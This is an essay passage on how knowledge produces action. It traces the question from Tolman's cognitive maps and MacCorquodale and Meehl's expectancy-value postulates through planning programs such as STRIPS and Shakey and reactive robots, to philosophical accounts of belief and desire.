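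The result became one of the most famous in psychology, but others have mostly failed to repeat it. In a meta-analysis published in January 2026, Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 studies, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people. The subjects chose the short cut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent they preferred a path right beside the blocked one, and in 26 per cent they had no preference. None of the six studies published in the twenty years after the original found the effect, although two research groups copied the apparatus and training closely.

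Critics have usually attributed the original result to the lamp, since a rat could reach the food's old location by running towards the light. The later experiments give this explanation little support, because rats almost never headed for the lamp when experimenters moved it, and only human subjects did so reliably. The scoring was also odd, because six shorter paths on the side away from the food did not count. Eight rats chose one of these paths, and the experimenters recorded their next choice instead. Duvelle and Grieves do not think any single flaw explains the original result, which remains an outlier.

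These failures damage the short cut as evidence for a broad map, and they damage the definition even more. Taken literally, the definition implies that most of the rats in eighty years of experiments did not expect food in the place where they had been eating it. More plausibly, many had some idea where the food had been but did something else. Duvelle and Grieves describe a version with human subjects in a virtual maze. The group that took the short cut most often was no better at pointing to the goal than the groups that did not take it. People who could point to the goal walked somewhere else, and the definition would count them as not expecting the goal to be where they pointed.

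### Expectancy times value

In *Principles of performance* (1955), Tolman finally treated the step from knowledge to action as a subject of its own. He called the tendency to act the performance vector. It grows with the animal's need, the attractiveness of the expected goal, and the strength of the expectation that the act will lead there, and it weakens with the effort the animal expects to make. In this account, expectation no longer has to produce the movement alone.

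Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, two psychologists at the University of Minnesota, had already set out a more exact version of this idea. They published a short paper on it in 1953, the year after Guthrie repeated his charge, and a long chapter on Tolman in 1954. They were not followers of Tolman, and the University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl* lists several of their own experiments on latent learning, including the 1951 paper "A failure to find the Blodgett effect".

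They wrote Tolman's unit of learning, the expectancy, as S1-R1-S2, for the present situation, the response and the situation that the animal expects to follow. Tolman had given an everyday example in the 1930s, which *Ambivalent Tolman* quotes: "this chair, if sat on, will lead to rest". The chair is S1, sitting is R1 and rest is S2. At the T-junction, the rat has one unit for turning left and finding food, and another for turning right and finding water. MacCorquodale and Meehl then stated a dozen postulates about these units, of which the following matter most here:

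- **Learning.** Each time S1-R1-S2 occurs, the expectancy grows, by smaller and smaller steps. Its upper limit is the proportion of times that S2 actually follows, so it approaches 1 if food is always there and 0.8 if food is there eight times in ten.
- **Extinction.** When R1 stops leading to S2, the expectancy weakens.
- **Generalization.** A situation that resembles S1 calls up the same expectancy, but more weakly.
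- **Inference.** If the animal already expects S2 and then finds something valuable there, it comes to expect the valuable thing too.
- **Value.** The value of a result (they called it valence) is the animal's present need multiplied by an attachment to that result, which grows as the animal consumes it.
- **Activation.** The tendency to make R1 in S1 is the strength of the expectancy multiplied by the value of S2.

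The activation postulate is the law that Guthrie had found missing. For example, the rat at the T-junction might have an expectancy of 0.8 that left leads to food and 0.9 that right leads to water. When it is hungry, food has a value of 10 and water 1. When it is thirsty, these values are reversed.

| State of the rat | Tendency to turn left | Tendency to turn right | Predicted turn |
|---|---|---|---|
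| Hungry | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | left |
| Thirsty | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | right |

The expectancies are the same in both rows, so the rat's knowledge has not changed. The thirsty rat turns the other way because its needs have changed the values. Unlike Hull's drive, each need multiplies only the results that satisfy it, so the rat can choose a direction without imperceptible chewing to guide it.

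Multiplying also gives more sensible answers than adding. Both give the same two turns in this example, but suppose the rat has eaten and drunk its fill, so that food and water are both worth 0. The products are 0, and the rat has no reason to move. The sums are 0.8 and 0.9, so a rat that wanted nothing would tend to run to the water. Or suppose a hungry rat has learned that the right arm is empty. Its expectancy of food there is 0, so the product is 0 however hungry it gets. Under addition, hunger alone would drive it into that arm.

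The rule also fits latent learning. A rat that has wandered through an unrewarded maze may have an expectancy of 0.9 that a certain turn leads to the goal box, but the empty box has a value of 0, so the tendency to make the turn is 0.9 × 0, or 0. Once the rat finds food there, the value rises to 10 and the tendency to 9, although the rat has had no further practice at the turn.

Without such a rule, it is not obvious that Tolman's theory predicts latent learning. Lambert (1956), in *A Logical Analysis of Tolman's Theory of Learning*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, cites MacCorquodale and Meehl's doubt that anyone could deduce the results of the famous experiments from the theory. If they were right, the experiments did not test it. This restates Guthrie's complaint as a problem of logic. Lambert rebuilt the theory in the notation of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* and derived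 some versions of latent learning. But he too had to assume a tendency to act, including "response tendency" among his undefined terms alongside demand and expectation.

### What the multiplication leaves open

MacCorquodale and Meehl answered the prediction question for simple cases, and their answer does not depend on precise measurements. With the values above, a hungry rat will turn left as long as its expectancy of food there is greater than 0.09. An experimenter can train the rat so that its expectancy is almost certainly above that value. Spence and Lippitt's rats mostly turned the way the rule predicts. The theory needs some random variation to account for the exceptions, as Hull's did.

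Little was known about these numbers, which matters more in harder cases. If the rat is both hungry and thirsty, and food and water are each worth 10, the tendencies are 8 and 9. The rat should turn right, but a small error in any of the four numbers could reverse the prediction. The learning postulate offers a way to estimate expectancies from the rat's training, but values are harder to estimate. If we infer the value of food from how often the rat chooses it, we cannot then use that value to explain the choice. We would have to measure it another way, perhaps by how fast the rat runs down a straight alley, and hope that the same number holds at the fork.

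The regress question has the same good answer as in Hull's theory, since the larger tendency simply wins.

The mechanism question is harder to settle, partly because of a distinction that MacCorquodale and Meehl drew in 1948. An intervening variable, in their strict sense, is only a convenient step in calculating what the animal does from what the experimenter does. A hypothetical construct is something the theorist supposes to exist in the animal, with properties beyond those in the formula. If expectancy and value are intervening variables, the psychologist has to multiply them but the rat does not, and the rat turns left for reasons the theory does not describe. If they are hypothetical constructs, something in the rat holds an expectancy, something holds a value, and some process combines them. That would be a mechanism, but in the 1950s nobody had located it in the animal.

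Tolman never made entirely clear which of these he meant. *Ambivalent Tolman* recounts that Koffka had accused him early on of replacing real processes with "mere fictitious constituents of a logical system". Tolman later accepted that psychology needed hypothetical constructs, but in 1959 he still described his concepts as aids to thinking.

The formula is also limited in how far ahead it applies. At the T-junction the food is one turn away. In Tolman and Honzik's maze, a correct turn at the first of the fourteen forks led only to the second fork, where no rat had ever eaten. MacCorquodale and Meehl addressed this with postulates under which a situation that leads to something valuable becomes valuable itself. Applied repeatedly, these postulates could extend value from the goal box back to the start. But the late-fed rats improved throughout the maze within a day of finding food. MacCorquodale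 and Meehl did not describe how value would spread back through fourteen forks before the next run in a rat that had eaten in the goal box once.

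## Plans and planning programs as the missing link, 1960 to 1991

George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram reprinted Guthrie's complaint in 1960, though they were on Tolman's side. In *Images and Plans* they divided psychologists into optimists, who expect behaviour to depend on stimuli in some simple way, and pessimists, who think it depends on how the animal pictures its world, and they sided with the pessimists. But they thought Guthrie had a point, which Tolman's supporters missed because it seemed obvious to them that a hungry rat will go and eat once it knows where the food is. They replied that the gap from knowledge to action "looks smaller than the gap from stimulus to action" but is still there.

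*Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) has a good explanation of how Tolman came to overlook the gap between map and action. He inferred a rat's map from watching it run, so he could easily work back from the map to the run. The rat has only the map, and has to get from there to the run on its own.

Miller, Galanter and Pribram made the same complaint about Wolfgang Köhler, the Gestalt psychologist who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. Köhler credited an animal with insight if it took in the whole layout of a problem and then solved it without a break. They granted that grasping the layout may well be necessary, but objected that Köhler had simply assumed that an ape that grasps it will do the right thing. They had once heard the psychologist Karl Lashley tell Köhler that his position was somewhat like that of a new bridge in Alaska. Nine miles of road, blasted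 out of the cliffs, led to a magnificent steel bridge, and on the far side Lashley found dense brush and a couple of bear trails.

Cognitive theorists had argued for decades that stimulus-response theory was too simple. Three of their allies now argued that cognitive theory was also too simple and needed more mechanisms to explain behaviour.

### The Image, the Plan and the hammer

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) tried to explain how a map leads to action. They called everything an organism knows its Image, which includes what Tolman meant by a map. They added the Plan, a hierarchical set of instructions that controls the order in which the organism acts, much as a program controls a computer. Someone who decides over breakfast to answer letters after lunch needs only the name of the activity at first. After lunch, the name expands into reading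 a letter, composing a reply and finding a stamp, and each of these expands into movements.

Their unit of behaviour was a loop, which they called a TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. The organism tests whether some condition holds. If it does not, the organism does something and tests again, and when the condition holds, it leaves the loop. Their standard example, which TECFA's *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* summarises, is hammering a nail:

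1. Test the nail. If its head is flush with the surface, stop. If it sticks up, go on to step 2.
2. Test the hammer. If it is down, lift it.
3. Bring the hammer down on the nail.
4. Go back to step 1.

Lifting and striking are small loops that together make up the "operate" part of the larger hammering loop. A carpenter's plan for building a shed could contain the hammering loop in the same way.

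The loop deals with the regress question, at least for hammering. A mismatch between the nail and the test is enough to start the hammering, just as a low temperature is enough to make a thermostat turn on the heating, so no part of the loop has to want the nail to go in. Its weakness, which CogSci Summaries also lists, is that it cannot end on its own if the test never succeeds. A carpenter with a bent nail would hammer forever unless some other plan interrupted.

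But having a plan to hammer a nail doesn't explain why a person starts hammering. *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) answers that people are alive, and a living creature is always carrying out some plan, so we only need to explain which one.

This reply is better than it sounds, because real animals are not at rest and waiting for a push, as the image of a rat buried in thought suggests. If the rat is always running some plan, then standing at the fork is one plan, going left is another, and a theory only has to explain the switch between them. But that switch is what Guthrie wanted explained. Miller and his co-authors placed values in the Image, along with the rest of what the organism knows, and used "intention" for the unfinished part of a plan already under way. A value stored in the Image is just more knowledge, though, and cannot start a plan. So the book stops the regress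 within a plan, where one test triggers one operation, but leaves open how the plan itself is selected.

### Working backward from a goal

A rat that finds food in an unfamiliar place has no stored plan for getting there and must put one together. By 1960 a computer program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), could do something similar. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had begun work on it in 1957, and their work strongly influenced Miller, Galanter and Pribram.

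GPS used a method called means-ends analysis. The method compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new, smaller goal, and the method is applied to that goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start because it needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the parent's problem is now how to reach the repair shop. GPS solved logic exercises and puzzles this way, using a table its programmers wrote that listed which operations reduce which differences.

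Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute adapted the method for a robot. As Fikes and Nilsson later recalled, Fikes had arrived from Carnegie Mellon in 1969 steeped in the GPS tradition. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a program that stores its knowledge of the world as a list of facts in formal logic. Each action available to the robot has an operator, which is a description with three main parts: the preconditions that must hold before the action is possible, a "delete list" of facts that the action makes false, and an "add list" of facts that it makes true. Any fact that an operator does not mention stays as it was. This convention spares the program from having to prove, every time the robot moves, that the furniture has not moved with it. (Computer scientists call the difficulty of saying what an action leaves unchanged the frame problem.)

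The rat at the T-junction makes a small STRIPS problem. The starting facts are that the rat is at the junction, food is at the left end and water is at the right end. Four operators are enough:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | rat at junction | rat at junction | rat at left end |
| Go right | rat at junction | rat at junction | rat at right end |
| Eat | rat and food in the same place | food in that place | rat has eaten |
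| Drink | rat and water in the same place | water in that place | rat has drunk |

Suppose the goal is "rat has eaten". That is not among the facts, so the program searches the add lists for it and finds it under "eat". Eating requires the rat and the food to be in the same place. The food is at the left end and the rat is not, so "rat at left end" becomes the new goal. The add list of "go left" contains it, and the precondition of "go left" already holds. The program applies "go left" to its list of facts, replacing "rat at junction" with "rat at left end", which makes "eat" possible. The plan is to go left and eat. If we change only the goal, to "rat has drunk", the same steps produce "go right, drink".

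Tolman had already credited the rat with most of what the operators contain. An operator's precondition, action and effect correspond closely to MacCorquodale and Meehl's S1-R1-S2. Planning programs add a goal, stated in the same terms as the facts, and a procedure for connecting the facts to the goal.

That procedure also handles the case that troubled MacCorquodale and Meehl, in which one meal at the end of fourteen forks improved the rats' choices throughout the maze. A program that tried every combination of turns would have 16,384 to check. Working backward from the goal box is much quicker. To get there, the rat must turn correctly at the fourteenth fork; to reach that fork, it must turn correctly at the thirteenth, and so on back to the start. The program can chain the fourteen operators together before the rat takes a step, so value doesn't need to spread back through the maze over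 repeated runs. This shows that a complete map and a single meal provide enough information to choose correctly at every fork, though it isn't evidence that rats plan this way.

### Why a search needs no chooser

An example that Nilsson and Fikes worked through shows how little is involved in a planner's apparent foresight, even though looking ahead seems to need someone to do it. A robot stands at place a, with object B at b and object C at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere other than c. The program, STRIPS, first plans to send the robot to c to push C away, but leaves C's destination open. It then turns to moving B, which requires the robot to be at b. Pushing C to b would leave the robot there, so STRIPS fills in b as the destination. The finished plan is to go to c, push C to b, and push B from b to k.

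A person who did this would probably get some credit for foresight. The program does it by matching symbols. If we replaced "robot" with G17 and "pushes" with G42 throughout, STRIPS would produce the same plan in the same number of steps. A clerk who didn't know what the symbols meant could carry out each comparison with pencil and paper. This answers the regress question more completely than the hammering loop did, because the procedure builds the plan as well as following it.

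A finished plan still only names the actions to take, so Guthrie could have repeated his complaint. Knowing that the plan is "go left, eat" does not move a rat any more than knowing where the food is. Nilsson and Fikes asked readers to distinguish operators from the routines that make the robot move. While it plans, the program applies operators to its list of facts, which changes nothing in the room.

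The robot was Shakey, which the Computer History Museum calls the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's reports from 1966 to 1972 and describes every step from plan to movement. STRIPS produces a sequence of intermediate actions such as "push" or "go to", and another program, PLANEX, starts each one in turn and monitors the results. Each intermediate action is a package of low-level ones such as "roll" and "tilt". A radio link carries the commands to the vehicle, where two motors turn the wheels. PLANEX carries out the plan without deliberating about whether to do so, because somebody built the computer to run it, roughly as an animal is active because it is alive.

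Shakey depended heavily on specially prepared surroundings. The engineers built its blocks for the purpose, painted them in uniform colours, and chose floor tiles with no visible markings so that the camera could pick out the objects. Even then, according to Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, forming and carrying out a plan took hours on a very good day. But Shakey did carry out its plans, so the theory did not leave this one machine, in its few tidy rooms, buried in thought.

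A person supplies the goal in STRIPS, and the program has no basis for preferring one goal to another. To turn the example into a theory of rats, hunger would have to set the goal to "rat has eaten", and thirst would have to set it to "rat has drunk". The mechanism for this might be simple, but STRIPS does not include it, or any equivalent of value. A hungry and thirsty rat could have both goals, and the program would look for a plan that achieves both. If the rat had time for only one, the program could not weigh the food against the water. MacCorquodale and Meehl's formula can do this, but it looks only one turn ahead.

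### Newell's principle of rationality

Newell (1980) stated the step from knowledge to action as a law in *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, republished in 1982. Engineers describe the same computer at several levels, as voltages, as bits or as a program's symbols. Newell proposed another level above these, at which we describe a system only by what it knows, what its goals are and what it can do. The law of behaviour at this level is the principle of rationality. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

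Newell's principle is nearly the same assumption that Miller, Galanter and Pribram accused Tolman's supporters of taking for granted. Unlike them, Newell stated it explicitly and acknowledged that it connects knowledge and goals to actions "without specification of any mechanism". The mechanism belongs one level down, where a problem-solving program searches for a way to reach the goal. The principle therefore addresses the prediction question in Guthrie's charge, while a program like STRIPS addresses the mechanism question.

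The principle doesn't always predict what an agent will do. If two actions both lead to the goal, it selects both. Newell added a rule that an agent with two goals will prefer an action that serves both. But at the T-junction, the left turn serves the goal of eating and the right turn serves the goal of drinking, so the rule doesn't settle the choice. He could have added more rules about preferences and risk, as economists and decision theorists had, but he did not think any set of rules would cover every case.

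Newell illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?" A princess's lover must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he will have to marry. The princess knows what is behind each door and signals to him which to open, but the story ends without revealing her choice. Newell argued that we could know everything she knows and wants and still be unable to work out which door she chose. He called the knowledge level radically incomplete, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may be explainable only at the level below.

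Newell thought that using a complete list of the princess's preferences to explain her choice abandoned the attempt to derive action from goals and knowledge. A list that specifies the choice in every possible situation only records what the agent would do. This criticism applies less to expectancy multiplied by value, provided that somebody can measure the values separately.

Newell defined knowledge as whatever we can attribute to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. The frightened rat that sits still is a problem for this definition, as it was for the 1946 definition of expectation. We must say either that the rat does not know where the food is or that it has another goal, such as safety, that outweighs eating. When an attribution of this kind fails, Newell could at least look at his working models of the underlying processes.

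He even offered a justification for Tolman's habit of imagining himself as a rat. An observer who takes on the agent's goals and looks at the same surroundings can work out what to do, and then predict that the agent will do it. Such predictions come easily because the observer solves the problem, and a psychologist can therefore make them for years without noticing that the theory doesn't describe any process in the agent.

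### Robots that do without plans

By the mid-1980s several researchers thought planning was the wrong answer. Philip Agre and David Chapman, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, blamed the 1960 book in particular for the word "execution", which suggests following a plan to the letter. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) described the usual design as a smart planner that hands its plan to a dumb executive, and gave several reasons to think this could not work outside a laboratory.

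One difficulty was the amount of computation that planning required. Chapman had proved that some of the problems a general planner must solve are intractable, and they get worse as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. Another difficulty was that the world changes while the robot is planning or carrying out the plan. Someone going to fetch a pen from the kitchen may find the kitchen door closed, or may pass a pen on a desk just outside. A planner can allow for the closed door if its programmer thought of it. The pen on the desk is harder to handle because no step of the plan has failed, so nothing prompts the program carrying out the plan to check the desk. A robot can replan each time something goes wrong, but Agre and Chapman compared this to waiting for your car to hit something before you change direction.

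They also pointed out that a plan refers to objects by names such as "block A", and the executive has to identify which object in front of it is block A. That was fairly easy with Shakey's painted blocks, but it is harder with luggage at an airport.

Their alternative was Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Pengi keeps no plan and works out each move afresh. A simple visual system picks out objects by their current role, such as "the bee I am chasing", and a network of logic gates uses this to choose the next move. Pengi can still take account of what might happen next. In one situation they describe, no ice cube lines up with the bee, so the penguin must first kick a cube against another one to bring it into line. A planning program would write out four steps and then have to keep checking that they still applied.

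Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, went further with real robots. In 1986 he described a robot with layers of simple control circuits. The lowest layer kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander about, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors, and a higher layer could override those below. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model than to rely on a stored description, which goes out of date.

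Such a robot has hardly any gap between knowledge and action, because very little of what it knows is separate from what it does. In this respect it resembles Tolman's sowbug and, in some ways, Guthrie's rat. In the panel discussion *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990), Reid Simmons, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, described the controllers of many mobile robots as essentially stimulus-response rules. He complained that they scale badly, since each new task tends to need more sensors or processors.

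They also have trouble with the kind of behaviour that led Tolman to the map. Pengi can see the whole board, but a rat at the T-junction can't see the whole maze, so it has to rely on memory instead of using the world as its own model. A designer could wire in a rule for hungry rats and another for thirsty ones, but Spence and Lippitt's rats had no chance to learn such rules.

Agre and Chapman accepted that people make plans, but thought that people use a plan as they would use directions to a subway station, as one resource among several in deciding what to do. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, had argued similarly in *Plans and Situated Actions* that plans are inherently vague and that people who try to make them precise misunderstand them. This is a convincing description of how people use plans. But STRIPS and PLANEX avoided the regress because the executive just did whatever came next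 on the list. If the agent has to interpret the plan, judge whether it is relevant and decide what to do about it, then something in the agent must understand plans and make decisions. Agre and Chapman acknowledged that interpreting a plan could be arbitrarily complex, and they had only begun to model how it works.

In his contribution to the panel, Agre traced the dispute to an ambiguity in the 1960 book. If an organism takes a plan from a library, or constructs one, and carries it out whole, the plan explains the orderly structure of its behaviour but makes that behaviour almost completely inflexible. If the organism puts the plan together as it goes along, this explains the flexibility, but the plan no longer explains the structure. Agre doubted that a plan could explain both.

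### Commitments that limit deliberation

The philosopher Michael Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack thought both sides had neglected one use of plans. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) starts from the fact that any real agent has limited time and computing power. The agent cannot weigh every option at every moment, because the situation will have changed before it finishes. In their design, a major role of a plan is to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do.

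An agent that adopts a plan commits to it. The plan is usually incomplete, so the agent still has to work out means and details, but the commitment determines which problems it works on. The commitment also filters new options: the agent first checks whether an option is compatible with what it already intends, and normally drops it if not. Only the remaining options are weighed against each other, which is slower. A second check can override the filter when an incompatible option looks important enough.

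The person going to the kitchen for a pen could stop on the way to water a plant, start a conversation or reconsider whether they need a pen at all. Someone with a settled intention spends no time on most of these options. They still consider the pen on the desk, because taking it serves the same purpose, and a fire in the hall, because of the override. Such an agent is less rigid than PLANEX but doesn't have to work out its next move from scratch at every moment, as Pengi does.

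This addresses a version of Guthrie's joke that he probably did not intend. A rat that went back to comparing the two arms after every step would be buried in thought, however good its map and its method of comparison. An intention ends the comparison and prevents the rat from restarting it while it acts.

The regress could return at the override. If the agent has to deliberate about whether an option deserves deliberation, the filter doesn't reduce the amount of deliberation. The check must therefore be quick and crude. A crude check will sometimes discard a better option or interrupt a good plan for no reason, and a designer has to decide which mistake matters more in the agent's surroundings. Bratman and colleagues accepted such mistakes as a consequence of having finite resources.

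They were less specific about the first decision, the one that produces the commitment. Their architecture includes a process that weighs competing options in light of the agent's beliefs and desires, but they specified it only at a high level. A rat that has already settled on the left arm can use the rest of their design to stay on course, but a rat still at the junction needs this process to choose an arm.

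## Philosophers on how a belief can move an agent

Bratman and his colleagues left open how an agent gets from beliefs and desires to a choice. Philosophers have argued about this step for centuries, mostly with people in mind rather than rats or robots. Some conclude that no amount of belief is enough to produce action. Others think that a state with no influence on action isn't a belief at all.

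### Ryle's regress and the stubborn tortoise

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that someone who acts intelligently must first consider a rule for acting and then apply it. On this view, a chess player would have to go over a maxim about protecting the king, for instance, before making a sensible move. But people can also consider maxims well or badly, and the player may think of one that is irrelevant to the position on the board. If every intelligent act needs an intelligent act of thinking before it, that thinking needs another before it, and so on without end, so the player would never make a move.

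The regress is a serious problem for any theory in which the rat consults its map, but a theorist can avoid it by denying that an agent has to consult what it knows. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leaving a room show they know how the door opens just by turning the knob, without putting the thought into words. Tolman could likewise have held that an expectation triggers the rat's turn directly. He would then have avoided Ryle's regress, but he would still have had to describe how the expectation triggers the turn.

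Lewis Carroll had published a similar puzzle about reasoning in 1895. Achilles asks a tortoise to accept that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles then gets it to accept that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise lets him write this in his notebook as a further premise, but still doesn't accept the conclusion. Months later they are still adding premises in this way. They have filled most of the notebook, and the tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one.

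Philosophers disagree about the point of the story, and *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise* (Engel 2004) counts at least four kinds of moral. Ryle drew one of them in a passage quoted in *Ryle's Lewis Carroll Argument* (2012). He thought that someone who knows a rule of inference has the ability to move from accepting some facts to accepting others, whereas the tortoise keeps collecting facts and never makes that move.

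Simon Blackburn applied the puzzle to action in "Practical Tortoise Raising" (1995). A tortoise at the T-junction could accept that it is hungry and that there is food on the left, and still stay where it is. Achilles could persuade it that a hungry animal should go where the food is, and even that going left now would be best, all things considered, and it still might not move. Adding facts to the rat's map did not make the rat turn, and judgements about what is good or reasonable won't make the tortoise turn if it treats each as one more thing to accept. Blackburn concluded that deliberation ends in action only if something besides facts and reasoning moves the agent.

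*La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* (2010) compares the two puzzles and sides with the tortoise in both. It argues that no norm of reasoning or conduct can "make the mind move" by itself, and that only the brute force of belief can. The comparison is useful because people who believe Carroll's first two statements normally just come to believe the third, and few philosophers would say they need a separate desire to do so. The regress therefore shows that an agent must make some step without a further premise that tells it to, but not that the step requires a desire.

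### Hume's division between belief and desire

David Hume thought that a belief could move an agent only with the help of a desire, which he called a passion. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he argued that reasoning can discover that one thing leads to another, but the discovery won't move us if we don't care about either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, for much of the twentieth century philosophers who studied practical reasoning soon turned to how beliefs and desires interact, and Hume's followers supplied several of the theories.

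Philosophers explain the difference between belief and desire by their direction of fit. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, introduces the idea with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper can use a list of groceries to decide what to buy or to record what they have bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is for shopping and in the list when it is an inventory. A belief is like the inventory because it is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the world is supposed to fit it.

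Michael Smith restated this in 1987 as a difference in what beliefs and desires tend to do. If a hungry rat believed that it was eating, the belief would tend to disappear once the rat noticed that its mouth was empty. A desire to eat would remain and would dispose the rat to try to eat.

This account explains why the rat's map could not by itself make the rat act. The map only recorded what was in the maze. The account also fits Spence and Lippitt's rats, which presumably had the same beliefs but different desires.

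But the desire can't be just another belief. "I want food" is a belief about oneself, and the tortoise would write it in the notebook with the rest. The desire has to move the animal without the animal first taking note of it. Smith's definition meets this requirement because it makes a desire a state that disposes its owner to act. Tolman and his colleagues did something similar in 1946 when they included the response in their definition of "expects". Including action in the definition of desire is more reasonable, since a frightened rat can then know where the food is and want it, but stay put because it wants safety more. However, calling a state a disposition to get food doesn't explain how it combines with the belief that food is on the left to produce a left turn rather than a right one.

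Some philosophers also deny that a separate desire is always necessary. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that when someone helps a stranger in need, we can say that the helper wanted to help, but this may follow only from the fact that the need moved them. Hume's followers reply that a depressed person may still believe that a walk would do them good but no longer feel any pull to take one. This example shows that this belief can occur without the motivation, though perhaps not that every belief can. Rats are an easier case, since a rat that has just eaten presumably still knows where the food is but doesn't go there.

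### A map by which we steer

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, described a belief as a map by which we steer. He suggested that when we say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous, we might mean only that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. If so, we don't have to explain how the chicken gets from the belief to the avoidance, because a state that played no part in steering the chicken would not be that belief.

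Ramsey's map is the guiding metaphor of Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988), according to Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*. Dretske wanted to explain how a state of the brain gets to be a map of this kind, and thought that ordinary conditioning could do it. Stich illustrates the process with a hungry rat in a box where pressing a bar delivers food only when a light is on:

1. Some state in the rat's brain, C, occurs only when the light is on. Dretske calls it an indicator of the light, just as smoke is an indicator of fire. At this stage C has no effect on bar pressing.
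2. The rat presses the bar while the light is on, and food arrives.
3. The food strengthens a connection from C to the pressing. A brain state unrelated to the light would not have coincided so well with the times when pressing pays. C therefore gains control of the pressing because of what it indicates.
4. C now has the function of indicating that the light is on. For Dretske, this makes it a representation, and it can now be wrong. If something else sets off C in the dark, the rat presses the bar because it has misrepresented the light.

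Dretske called this process recruitment and also used it to explain desire. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) summarises the theory as holding that a pure desire for food is the tendency for such connections to form when a movement brings food.

Dretske's theory distinguishes what triggers a movement from what explains why the animal is built to respond that way. In an example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the program are what Dretske calls structuring causes. When the light goes on, activity in the rat's brain triggers the pressing. This activity triggers pressing and not, for instance, scratching because it indicated the light in the past.

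Dretske's rat can't be buried in thought, because its belief came into existence as a cause of movement. No part of the rat has to interpret C and decide what to do about it. But the rat looks much like Thorndike's. Dretske has added a reason to call the starting point of a stimulus-response connection a belief, but it is not obvious that the rat has gained any of the flexibility that Tolman wanted a map to explain.

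Ludwig presses this point with the example of believing that someone has insulted you. A timid person who believes this may do nothing, while an angry one may return the insult, throw a punch or start plotting the other person's downfall. The possible responses are endless because what a belief leads to depends on everything else the person believes and wants. A theory that explains why C causes one movement doesn't explain why it later causes a different one. Dretske could say that training gives C a role in producing many different acts, depending on the animal's other states. Ludwig replies that reinforcement can link a state to a movement, but that it is hard to see how it could give C such an open-ended role. *Content, intention, and explanation* raises a related problem about series of acts that make sense only because of the goal they lead to, such as the turns in a long maze.

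Stich objects that Dretske hasn't settled what C represents. C indicates that the light is on, but it also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich could find nothing in the idea of a function that picks out one of these. The choice matters because only the last of these is an expectancy of the kind Tolman proposed. Dretske describes how a state comes to move the rat but leaves open whether the rat knows what its movement will bring about.

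Ludwig also objects that C gets its function, and so its meaning, only by coming to cause the pressing, so its meaning can't be the reason it came to do so. The reason is that C already indicated the light. This is a problem for Dretske, who wanted to show that what people believe helps explain what they do. It weakens his answer to Guthrie less, since C is still connected to the rat's legs, whatever we call it.

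### Are unrewarded rats a counterexample?

Dretske's theory seems to rule out latent learning. Until Blodgett's rats found food, nothing connected their brain states to the turns that led to the goal box. Those states may have indicated where the rats were, but by Dretske's standard they did not yet represent the route. The rats then improved suddenly, which left little time for reward to recruit a separate state for each turn.

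*Representation and unexploited content* argues that a theory of representation must allow for content that a system has but cannot yet use. This is a general objection to teleosemantics, the family of theories in which what a state represents depends on its function. Dretske's and Millikan's theories are both teleosemantic.

Dretske does have a reply. On the unrewarded days the rats went round corners and backed out of blind alleys, and getting out of the maze may have rewarded them a little. A state that indicated the third fork could have acquired the function of indicating it while guiding the rat's wandering, and it would then represent the third fork whatever the rat did there later. This reply may well save the content, but it leaves the sudden improvement unexplained. It meets Ludwig's problem of the insult again, because a state that reward had connected to one movement now has to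 control another without further training.

Millikan can reply differently, because she assigns functions primarily to the mechanisms that produce and use representations. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism for matching its surroundings. If the animal sits on something no chameleon has ever sat on, its new colour still has the function of hiding it. Similarly, a rat's map of a new maze could get its function from a mapping system that helped the rat's ancestors find their way. Dretske can't easily give this answer, because he wanted beliefs to explain behaviour through what the individual animal has learned.

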